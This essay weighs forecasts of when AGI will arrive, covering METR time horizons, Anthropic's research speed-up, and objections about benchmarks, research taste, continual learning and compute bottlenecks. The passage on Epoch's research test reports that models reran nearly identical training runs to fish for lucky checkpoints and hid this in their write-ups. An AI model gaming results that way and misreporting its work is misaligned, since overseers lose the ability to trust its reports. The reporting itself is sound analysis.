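One way to turn progress into dates is to extrapolate time horizons. The preview of Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours in May. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times longer, or 5.75 doublings (log₂ 54). Reaching it would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 40 months if it doubles every seven.

METR previously estimated that horizons double every seven months, or roughly triple each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update METR released in January 2026, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table counts from May 2026.

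| AI completes, at 80% success, a task of | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | June 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | February 2028 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | March 2029 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

An AI that can do a month's work alone would arrive within two years of December 2026 at either of the faster rates, but not at the slower one. If newer models have moved ahead of the trend since May, each doubling they have gained brings the dates forward by one doubling time. The choice of goal affects the date about as much as the pace does. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to do year-long tasks would get 2029 or later from the same data.

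The same analysis attributes the fast pace largely to reinforcement learning, which labs could expand very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow no faster than their total computing power. The analysis therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median forecast of three years until AGI.

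The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, measurement error alone could move a projected date by 15 months. Much of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's updated test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month-long horizon is far beyond most of what the test can measure, and an AI that reached it might automate much of AI research without being AGI.

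### From a faster lab to AGI

If Anthropic keeps its doubled pace, two more years would bring four years' worth of progress at the 2024–2025 rate. They would bring six if the pace doubles again after the first year, and 2.6 at METR's low figure of 1.3. Nobody has shown how much progress separates current models from AGI, so none of these totals implies a date. The case for two years depends partly on compounding, which would have to supply a third of the progress in the six-year total.

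METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of individual bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, its assessment covers only half the period of a two-year forecast.

Pachocki expects that AI could bring a sudden run of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly started resolving open problems, but concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments. Mathematics may be easier to transform because a model can check a proof without waiting for a training run. His better argument is that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and an AI might find several quickly.

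People who extend Anthropic's data get early dates for full automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But in February 2026, before most of the evidence in this section existed, Kwa built a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR published it as preliminary work. Starting from recent data and assuming that the latest slope will last both make the forecast date earlier.

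The AI Futures Project reacted the most strongly. It reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a lab's programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, though they had more confidence in their model. Even the author with the earliest forecast then gave no better than even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the November update, all the authors thought such AI was likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

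By giving TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, they also imply that it could follow automated research within months. If TED-AI can come only after automated research, someone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance by then must give automated research at least a 50% chance by some earlier date in 2027. No lab has automated its research, so nobody has been able to measure how quickly AGI would follow.

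The update depends heavily on METR's report, because its main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The group's original model also used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more AI would have to improve before it could automate coding. The AI Futures Project's account of rapid acceleration is therefore a forecast built on METR's measurements, not independent confirmation of them. If Anthropic's true speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 1.9, or if AI caused much less than 80% of it, the update loses most of its support.

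The condition about a deliberate slowdown is already relevant. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security had not improved enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs are continuing, but that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and compliance work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. A six-week delay is small compared with the uncertainty in these forecasts, but losing that many people from capabilities research could slow Anthropic for longer, unless AI can already do their work.

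## Objections about what current AI still cannot do

Sceptics doubt that AI could take over from the engineers Anthropic has reassigned. They point to abilities that today's models lack, and argue that developing them will take more than two years or require a different kind of AI.

### Benchmarks and messy work

Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. Ramez Naam objects that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. In November 2026, he argued that this real-world horizon is also growing more slowly. If he is right, forecasts based on METR's tests predict AGI too early.

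Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He estimates that the real-world horizon, meaning the length of human work that AI can complete with 80% success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For similar models, he estimates that METR's benchmark would give horizons of about six and nine hours, respectively 41 and 33 times as long. The benchmark estimates rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index.

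The company figures and METR's horizons come from quite different procedures. This is how OpenAI's compare.

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained software problems with a clear goal | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Task length | Based on skilled people who are new to the task | An estimate of the time a human would need |
| Judge of success | An automatic scoring program | An AI classifier |
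| Causes of failure | Mostly the AI's own limits | Also vague requests and faulty tools |

OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

Naam accepts that a specialist might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its standard. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to factors of about three and four. If AI's real-world horizon doubled every four months, it would close those gaps in seven or eight months, or in 20 or 21 months without the allowance. Naam's claim that the real-world horizon is doubling much more slowly than that is therefore the more serious part of his case. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have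 on the benchmark trend.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve, the type METR uses, fitted to each month's pair of figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in those seven months. This calculation is crude, especially at 80%, but it suggests that agents are getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

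Some of that unreliability may come from the requests rather than the AI. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. A researcher who can check the output and try again gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company could not replace the researcher with that agent. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus called 50% a low bar and asked for results at 95% or 99%. He also pointed out that METR's graph covers only software development.

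Even within software and research, AI performance is very uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These results cast doubt on the common assumption that AI has mastered coding and lacks only judgement.

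METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, and few penalties for mistakes. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports fast gains by public models and growing difficulty in measuring them.

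METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of task length by measuring how much AI helps people. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study only partly answers Naam, because it tested a single task with an easily measured result. But it shows that a newer model can save a researcher hours even if it can't be trusted to work alone.

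Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, which is about double the author's previous estimate but still far below what the AI Futures Project expects. Someone can therefore accept very strong benchmark results and still reject a two-year timeline.

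### Research taste

AI can't fully automate its own development without research taste. If current models lack it, human researchers will continue to limit the pace, and the feedback loop behind many two-year timelines will not take off. This worry extends beyond sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that people discussing the AI Futures Project's November update treated research taste as the main limiting factor.

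Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips, without internet access, to find a new way of improving a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

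On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and barely mentioned them in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

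Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty is carrying out a good idea, not just having one.

However, Epoch set a high standard by comparing the models with a published success, which most human projects never produce. An average researcher with the same computing budget might not have matched the human method either. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

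In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate each one, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the two AI papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

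R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two agents that did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers told them that their papers were not good enough, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also spent less than half of their budgets, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

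Originality earned the highest mark either of the agents' papers received, 3 out of 4. The agents' main weaknesses seemed to be a lack of persistence and a poor sense of what counts as good evidence. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The two reviewers whom R&D World quotes, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, also co-wrote the study. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. When one leading conference sent the same papers to two committees, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores this low are hard to attribute to bad luck, and the faults the reviewers found also appear in the detailed logs.

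Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one from the start-up Intology that a major language-research conference accepted in 2025, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. But they argue that a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 change

The claim that AI can't do any original intellectual work has become difficult to defend. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that other proofs have continued to come out quickly.

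Sceptics can object that AI merely recombines known techniques, and that is true of some results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* covers an answer that the statistician Edgar Dobriban obtained from the model, which combined existing methods in an unusual way. But much human research also recombines known techniques. If recombination can settle problems that defeated experts for decades, it is no longer obvious that AI research needs anything more.

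A better objection is that mathematics gives AI unusually good feedback. Someone else has already chosen the question, and a computer can check a proof exactly, without an experiment. Labs can also reward a model for correct proofs during reinforcement learning. But in open-ended research, nobody can write a program that decides whether a question was worth asking.

Yet Epoch's task did have a measurable score, and the models still failed it. Unlike in mathematics, each attempt required a training run that used a lot of computing power and gave a noisy result, so a useless method could look good by chance. Success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to research with exact tests that need little computing power, such as making code run faster. It should carry over less well where each test needs a lot of computing power, and worst where even experts disagree about whether the work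 succeeded. AI research includes all three kinds of work. In runs by the AI company Prime Intellect, which also kept its agents offline, none produced a fundamentally new method, though some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others.

These tests also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 failed to solve Dobriban's problem after about 20 hours of work by several agents, but GPT-5.6 solved it in 90 minutes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models. A second failure would be much stronger evidence than the first, because it would show that the weakness remained even as models became far better at mathematics.

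### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the lack of continual learning the best-known objection to short timelines. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A language model may pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. Patel saw no obvious way to make such learning last, so he concluded that these models would not replace most office workers within a few years.

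Patel compared using AI to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get AI to help produce his podcast, and rated it five out of ten at simple language tasks. He thought that if all AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

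Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn any office job as easily as a person does. He expected very fast progress after that, because every copy of a model could share what the others had learned.

A contributor to *AI 2027* replied that their only serious disagreement was about the second date, and gave human-like learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The contributor argued that research will speed up once AI can do the coding, so an invention that looks seven years away will arrive much sooner. This assumes that AI can help invent a human-like learning method before it has one, which again depends on whether AI has research taste.

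Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed the idea that models would need an entirely different way of learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can do much the same. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, added that once he works out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved. That helps with recurring tasks, but less with a job that keeps changing.

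Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI labs were paying for training exercises in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel took this as evidence that the labs were not close to building a human-like learner, since such an AI could pick up these skills at work. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a lab might buy the exercises to improve next year's product while also working on a better learner.

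Labs have so far eased the problem partly by helping models keep better notes. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, summarises a long session and continues from the summary. Patel complained in 2025 that it would then undo hard-won improvements because the summary had left out the reason for them. Better notes can still make a large difference. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, without any change to the model, when the software around it kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them.

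Taking notes is not the same as learning a skill, though. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced a test that uses a complex board game to see whether models improve with experience. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the results suggest that they struggle to.

Patel, one of the best-known advocates of this objection, still thinks that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job as humans do, but he no longer expects this to hold back AI for as long. In November 2026, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expects superintelligence by 2030. That is two years before the date by which he had earlier given AI even odds of learning this way. His timeline is now short, though longer than two years.

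### Whether AGI needs a new method

Some critics argue that AGI requires something language models can't acquire from more data, computing power and practice. On this view, the labs' recent progress has not brought AGI any closer.

Yann LeCun argues that current AI lacks an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and he is now trying to build one. In 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this and that even a far larger language model would not learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. Their success does not refute his broader claim, because describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot's hand, but it does show that text contains more knowledge of the physical world than he had supposed.

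François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as skill at learning new things efficiently. On that definition, a model that has practised a million similar problems may be very capable without being very intelligent. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Language models did poorly on his first set of puzzles for years, until a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a huge amount of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled on the third set, ARC-AGI-3, which drops players into unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently they work out what to do. In March 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* quoted a description of ARC-AGI-3 as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark", meaning the only test of agents that still had much room for improvement.

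Critics can look evasive when they replace each beaten test with a harder one, but Chollet's approach is easier to defend because a test of *new* problems has to change once developers start training for it. Still, each test that AI systems beat is evidence against the claim that current methods can't reach that level, and the critic then has to explain why the next test is different.

Gary Marcus wants AI that combines neural networks with symbolic tools (software that follows explicit rules). In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI is at least very close to doing this. Another was to watch a film and explain what is going on, a challenge he was still using in May 2026. He also listed cooking in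 an unfamiliar kitchen, which would need a capable robot.

Marcus now attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than to larger models. He may be right, but that would weaken his argument for a long wait, because the labs would already be using the kind of tools he recommends and their systems would no longer be the pure language models he criticised. AGI built from a language model and such tools could arrive in 2028, earlier than he expects, even if he is right that the tools are necessary.

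### Too slow, or the wrong route

Naam's figures, the failed research tests and the lack of continual learning are mainly reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive within two years. The limits they describe need not be permanent. If one essential ability stayed missing until 2029, the two-year forecast would be wrong, even if ordinary improvements to current models then supplied it.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, takes roughly this position. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that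 fold laundry at about human speed.

LeCun, Chollet and Marcus (with the qualification about tools) object to the route that current AI research is taking towards AGI. If they are right, continuing the current trends in models will never produce AGI, though someone might still find the missing method soon, perhaps with AI's help.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI needs a new method and, if it does, a 20% chance that researchers will find it and make it work within two years. If no new method is needed, the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance in that time. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 32%. If the forecaster became certain that current methods would fail, the chance would fall only to 20%. An equally certain forecaster who expected a new method to take decades to find would put the chance close to zero. The argument about dates therefore depends at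 least as much on how quickly researchers could replace current methods as on whether those methods are enough.

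## Objections about bottlenecks in research and the economy

Many sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly, but doubt that this will bring AGI within two years, or that AGI would transform the economy soon after it arrived. They argue that the work AI doesn't speed up will limit overall progress. For example, if AI did half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would get only twice as much done, because the other half would take as long as before.

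### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *p*) years for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* years for the rest, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12, while METR put the company's at about 1.9. With *s* = 12, a total speed-up of 1.9 means that *p* is about 0.52. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the total would rise only to about 2.1, because people would still have to do the other 48%.

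| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 12 times as fast | Total speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

People who expect AGI soon reply that *p* rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Raising *p* from 52% to 90% would triple the total speed-up, even if AI got no faster at the tasks it already does. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, and a tenfold speed-up at *s* = 12 would require AI to do 98% of the work.

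These numbers only illustrate the limit. The figure of 12 comes from casual polls about individuals, and the 1.9 measures benchmark scores rather than research output. If good ideas were getting harder to find, a lab could do five times as much research and see its scores rise only twice as fast. If AI alone accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.7, as METR's estimates imply, *p* falls to 0.45 and the ceiling to 1.8. The formula also assumes people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but someone with a very fast coding tool will probably write more code.

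### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa allowed for that change of habits when he analysed the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output per person. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. In his simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

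The answer depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for left and right shoes (a spare left shoe is useless) and very high for butter and margarine. If code and other research work were like left and right shoes, code output could at most have doubled, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, provided the extra code is worth having. At an elasticity of about 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and research output would still be about 2.7 times as high.

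That proviso about the code is the weak point, because AI tends to write more lines for the same function and people ask it for scripts they would never have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 per researcher. A colleague who reviewed a draft thought the true increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times than to eight, which would cut the gain to about 1.6 in the same model.

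Data from outside the labs support the colleague's caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised coding activity, measured in saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total app use did not rise.

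Quartz (2026) reported that developers using the latest tools wrote 741% more lines of code, or 8.4 times as many, while releases rose by only 20%. Kwa inferred from almost the same increase in lines of code that researchers had more than doubled their output.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two much closer to complements than to substitutes. If the same figure held between code and other work at Anthropic, then in Kwa's model coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and researchers would spend under 2% of their time coding. Nobody describes the company that way, so either Anthropic's researchers run into fewer bottlenecks than ordinary developers do, or much of the new code is worth little.

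There is some reason to think AI labs face fewer bottlenecks in improving their models than developers face in bringing apps to market. A new app has to pass review and compete for customers, while a better training method only has to work. App releases and downloads are therefore better evidence of how fast AI changes the economy than of how fast a lab can improve its models.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

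If a lab's researchers each work 2.8 times as fast, its models improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because the lab tests most ideas by training something, which takes chips and time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a rough rule in which the pace of progress is the speed of the researchers to the power 0.55, multiplied by the amount of computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, a lab with the same chips and researchers who are 2.8 times as fast would progress only 1.8 times as fast. To progress ten times as fast, it would need researchers who are 66 times as fast.

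Under Greenblatt's rule, the benefit of faster researchers has no ceiling, since more speed always helps a little more. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, there would be a ceiling, and past some point even perfect researchers would just be waiting for results. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Better researchers can save chips by picking more promising experiments, testing ideas on small models, stopping failing runs early and writing more efficient code. Their discoveries also let existing chips do more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

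But researchers made those gains while their supply of chips was growing very fast, so the record does not show how quickly algorithms improve when the supply stays flat. A technique that works on a small model can also fail on a large one. And AI systems that do research need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments and for paying customers.

Adding AI agents to research may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. More agents solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments the benefit of adding agents shrank very quickly on harder problems and sometimes seemed to disappear. Naam admits that the data are thin, and he extrapolates to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tried. Many people also credit a large swarm of agents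 with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which would be evidence against his argument.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors tried to calculate when AI progress would accelerate with no additional staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms increase the amount of improvement that follows by more than 1%. The gain has an effect by two routes:

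- It changes how hard the next discovery is. Call this effect *a*, the percentage change in new improvements from a 1% gain in efficiency.
- It makes AI more capable, by *b* per cent, and each 1% of extra capability adds *c* per cent to new improvements.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 for *a*, *b* and *c*, the sum is 0.82, so each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the last and growth slows. If AI became twice as useful in research, *c* would rise to 0.8 and the sum to 1.14, so growth would speed up. Any of the bottlenecks can later lower *c* again, so the acceleration may not last.

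Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on what engineers say about how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Productivity doubles every eight points at 9%, compared with every five at 15%. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are shaky evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also published this calculation in September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its study of Anthropic.

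AGI could arrive within two years even if the feedback loop is below the threshold. The threshold applies to a lab whose chips and staff have stopped growing, but labs keep adding both. With growing investment, AI progress could speed up for years and reach AGI, helped by a feedback loop too weak to sustain the acceleration on its own.

Some critics think that spending already explains most of the acceleration METR saw. Noah Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to Naam, their analysis suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though it doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

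Some of the doubters work at frontier labs. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay that an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among those unconvinced by METR's study. Critics complained about the redactions or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection. If Anthropic's new pace comes mostly from spending on chips for experiments and for running AI agents, the company can sustain it only as long as investors fund that spending.

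### Would a lab let AI spend its chips?

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly released language models, replied to *AI 2027* around the spring of 2025 in *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that computing power is so scarce at the top labs that they are unlikely to let AI systems doing research freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. Most of it goes to fairly low-risk improvements for the next model. Even a capable AI system might therefore have to wait for chips behind human teams with proven ideas.

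Lambert also thought the research itself is hard to automate. An AI can work to improve a score such as pretraining loss, but he did not think that improving scores would have led anyone to build GPT-3. Much of the other work is exploring data and following hunches. While building the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. He called this a lucky find and doubted that anyone could have reached it by steady optimisation.

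Dwarkesh Patel has since paid for a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, which fits Lambert's view that data matter most. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which Patel considers ordinary work for machine learning researchers with no other expertise. If he is right, an AI that can do the rest of their job can probably do this too. However, the study covers only pretraining, and Lambert's lucky find came from the later stages, where teams blend many partly trained versions of a model and judge the results partly by feel.

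Lambert's predictions have had mixed results. He expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, whereas METR has since measured an acceleration, at least on benchmarks. He also expected AI to work alongside human researchers for a few years rather than take off on its own, which is close to what Anthropic's employees told METR in the autumn of 2026.

He proposed watching how labs divide their chips between research and serving customers. If a little more computing power for research brought runaway progress, labs would move chips from customers to research. He expected research's share to fall instead. But even a lab that expected runaway progress might keep serving customers, because they help pay for the next batch of chips.

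### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

These limits explain most of the gap between Ege Erdil's and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. In their November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo left OpenAI years ago, so in this case the insider expects such AI to arrive later.

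Erdil said the premise they disagree about is the "software-only singularity". This is the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement will continue through many orders of magnitude before it stalls, even with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence does not justify much confidence in this hypothesis, and gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

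Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI research in 2027 only slightly more likely than not to come true. Once AI research is automated, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear.

Two people who agree about the first step could still end up this far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both give an 80% chance that labs will automate their research in time. If one gives a 65% chance that an explosion would follow before 2029 and the other gives 25%, their totals are 52% and 20%. Evidence that AI is taking over more of a lab's work would do little to narrow the gap. They would need to see what happens to progress when the work is automated and the supply of chips stays flat, and no lab has run that experiment.

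Kokotajlo's answer about data efficiency does not resolve this objection either. He expects faster research to fix that weakness quickly, but Erdil doubts that research will speed up.

Erdil's 20% and his median of 2040 for full automation together suggest about ten percentage points of probability a year until the end of 2028, then only two or three a year until 2040. The comparison is loose, because full automation may include physical work that an AI expert could not do. Still, he seems to see two possible futures, one in which the loop takes off soon and another in which AI spreads through the economy one hard problem at a time.

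His own forecast has changed a lot. In 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, they appeared on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean 2055.

### AI that is good mainly at improving AI

Even an intelligence explosion might improve only some abilities. Labs could end up with AI that is superb at mathematics, coding and raising benchmark scores but no better at running a hotel. Cunningham and colleagues treat the breadth of improvement as a separate question, because the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, while most of the economy needs others.

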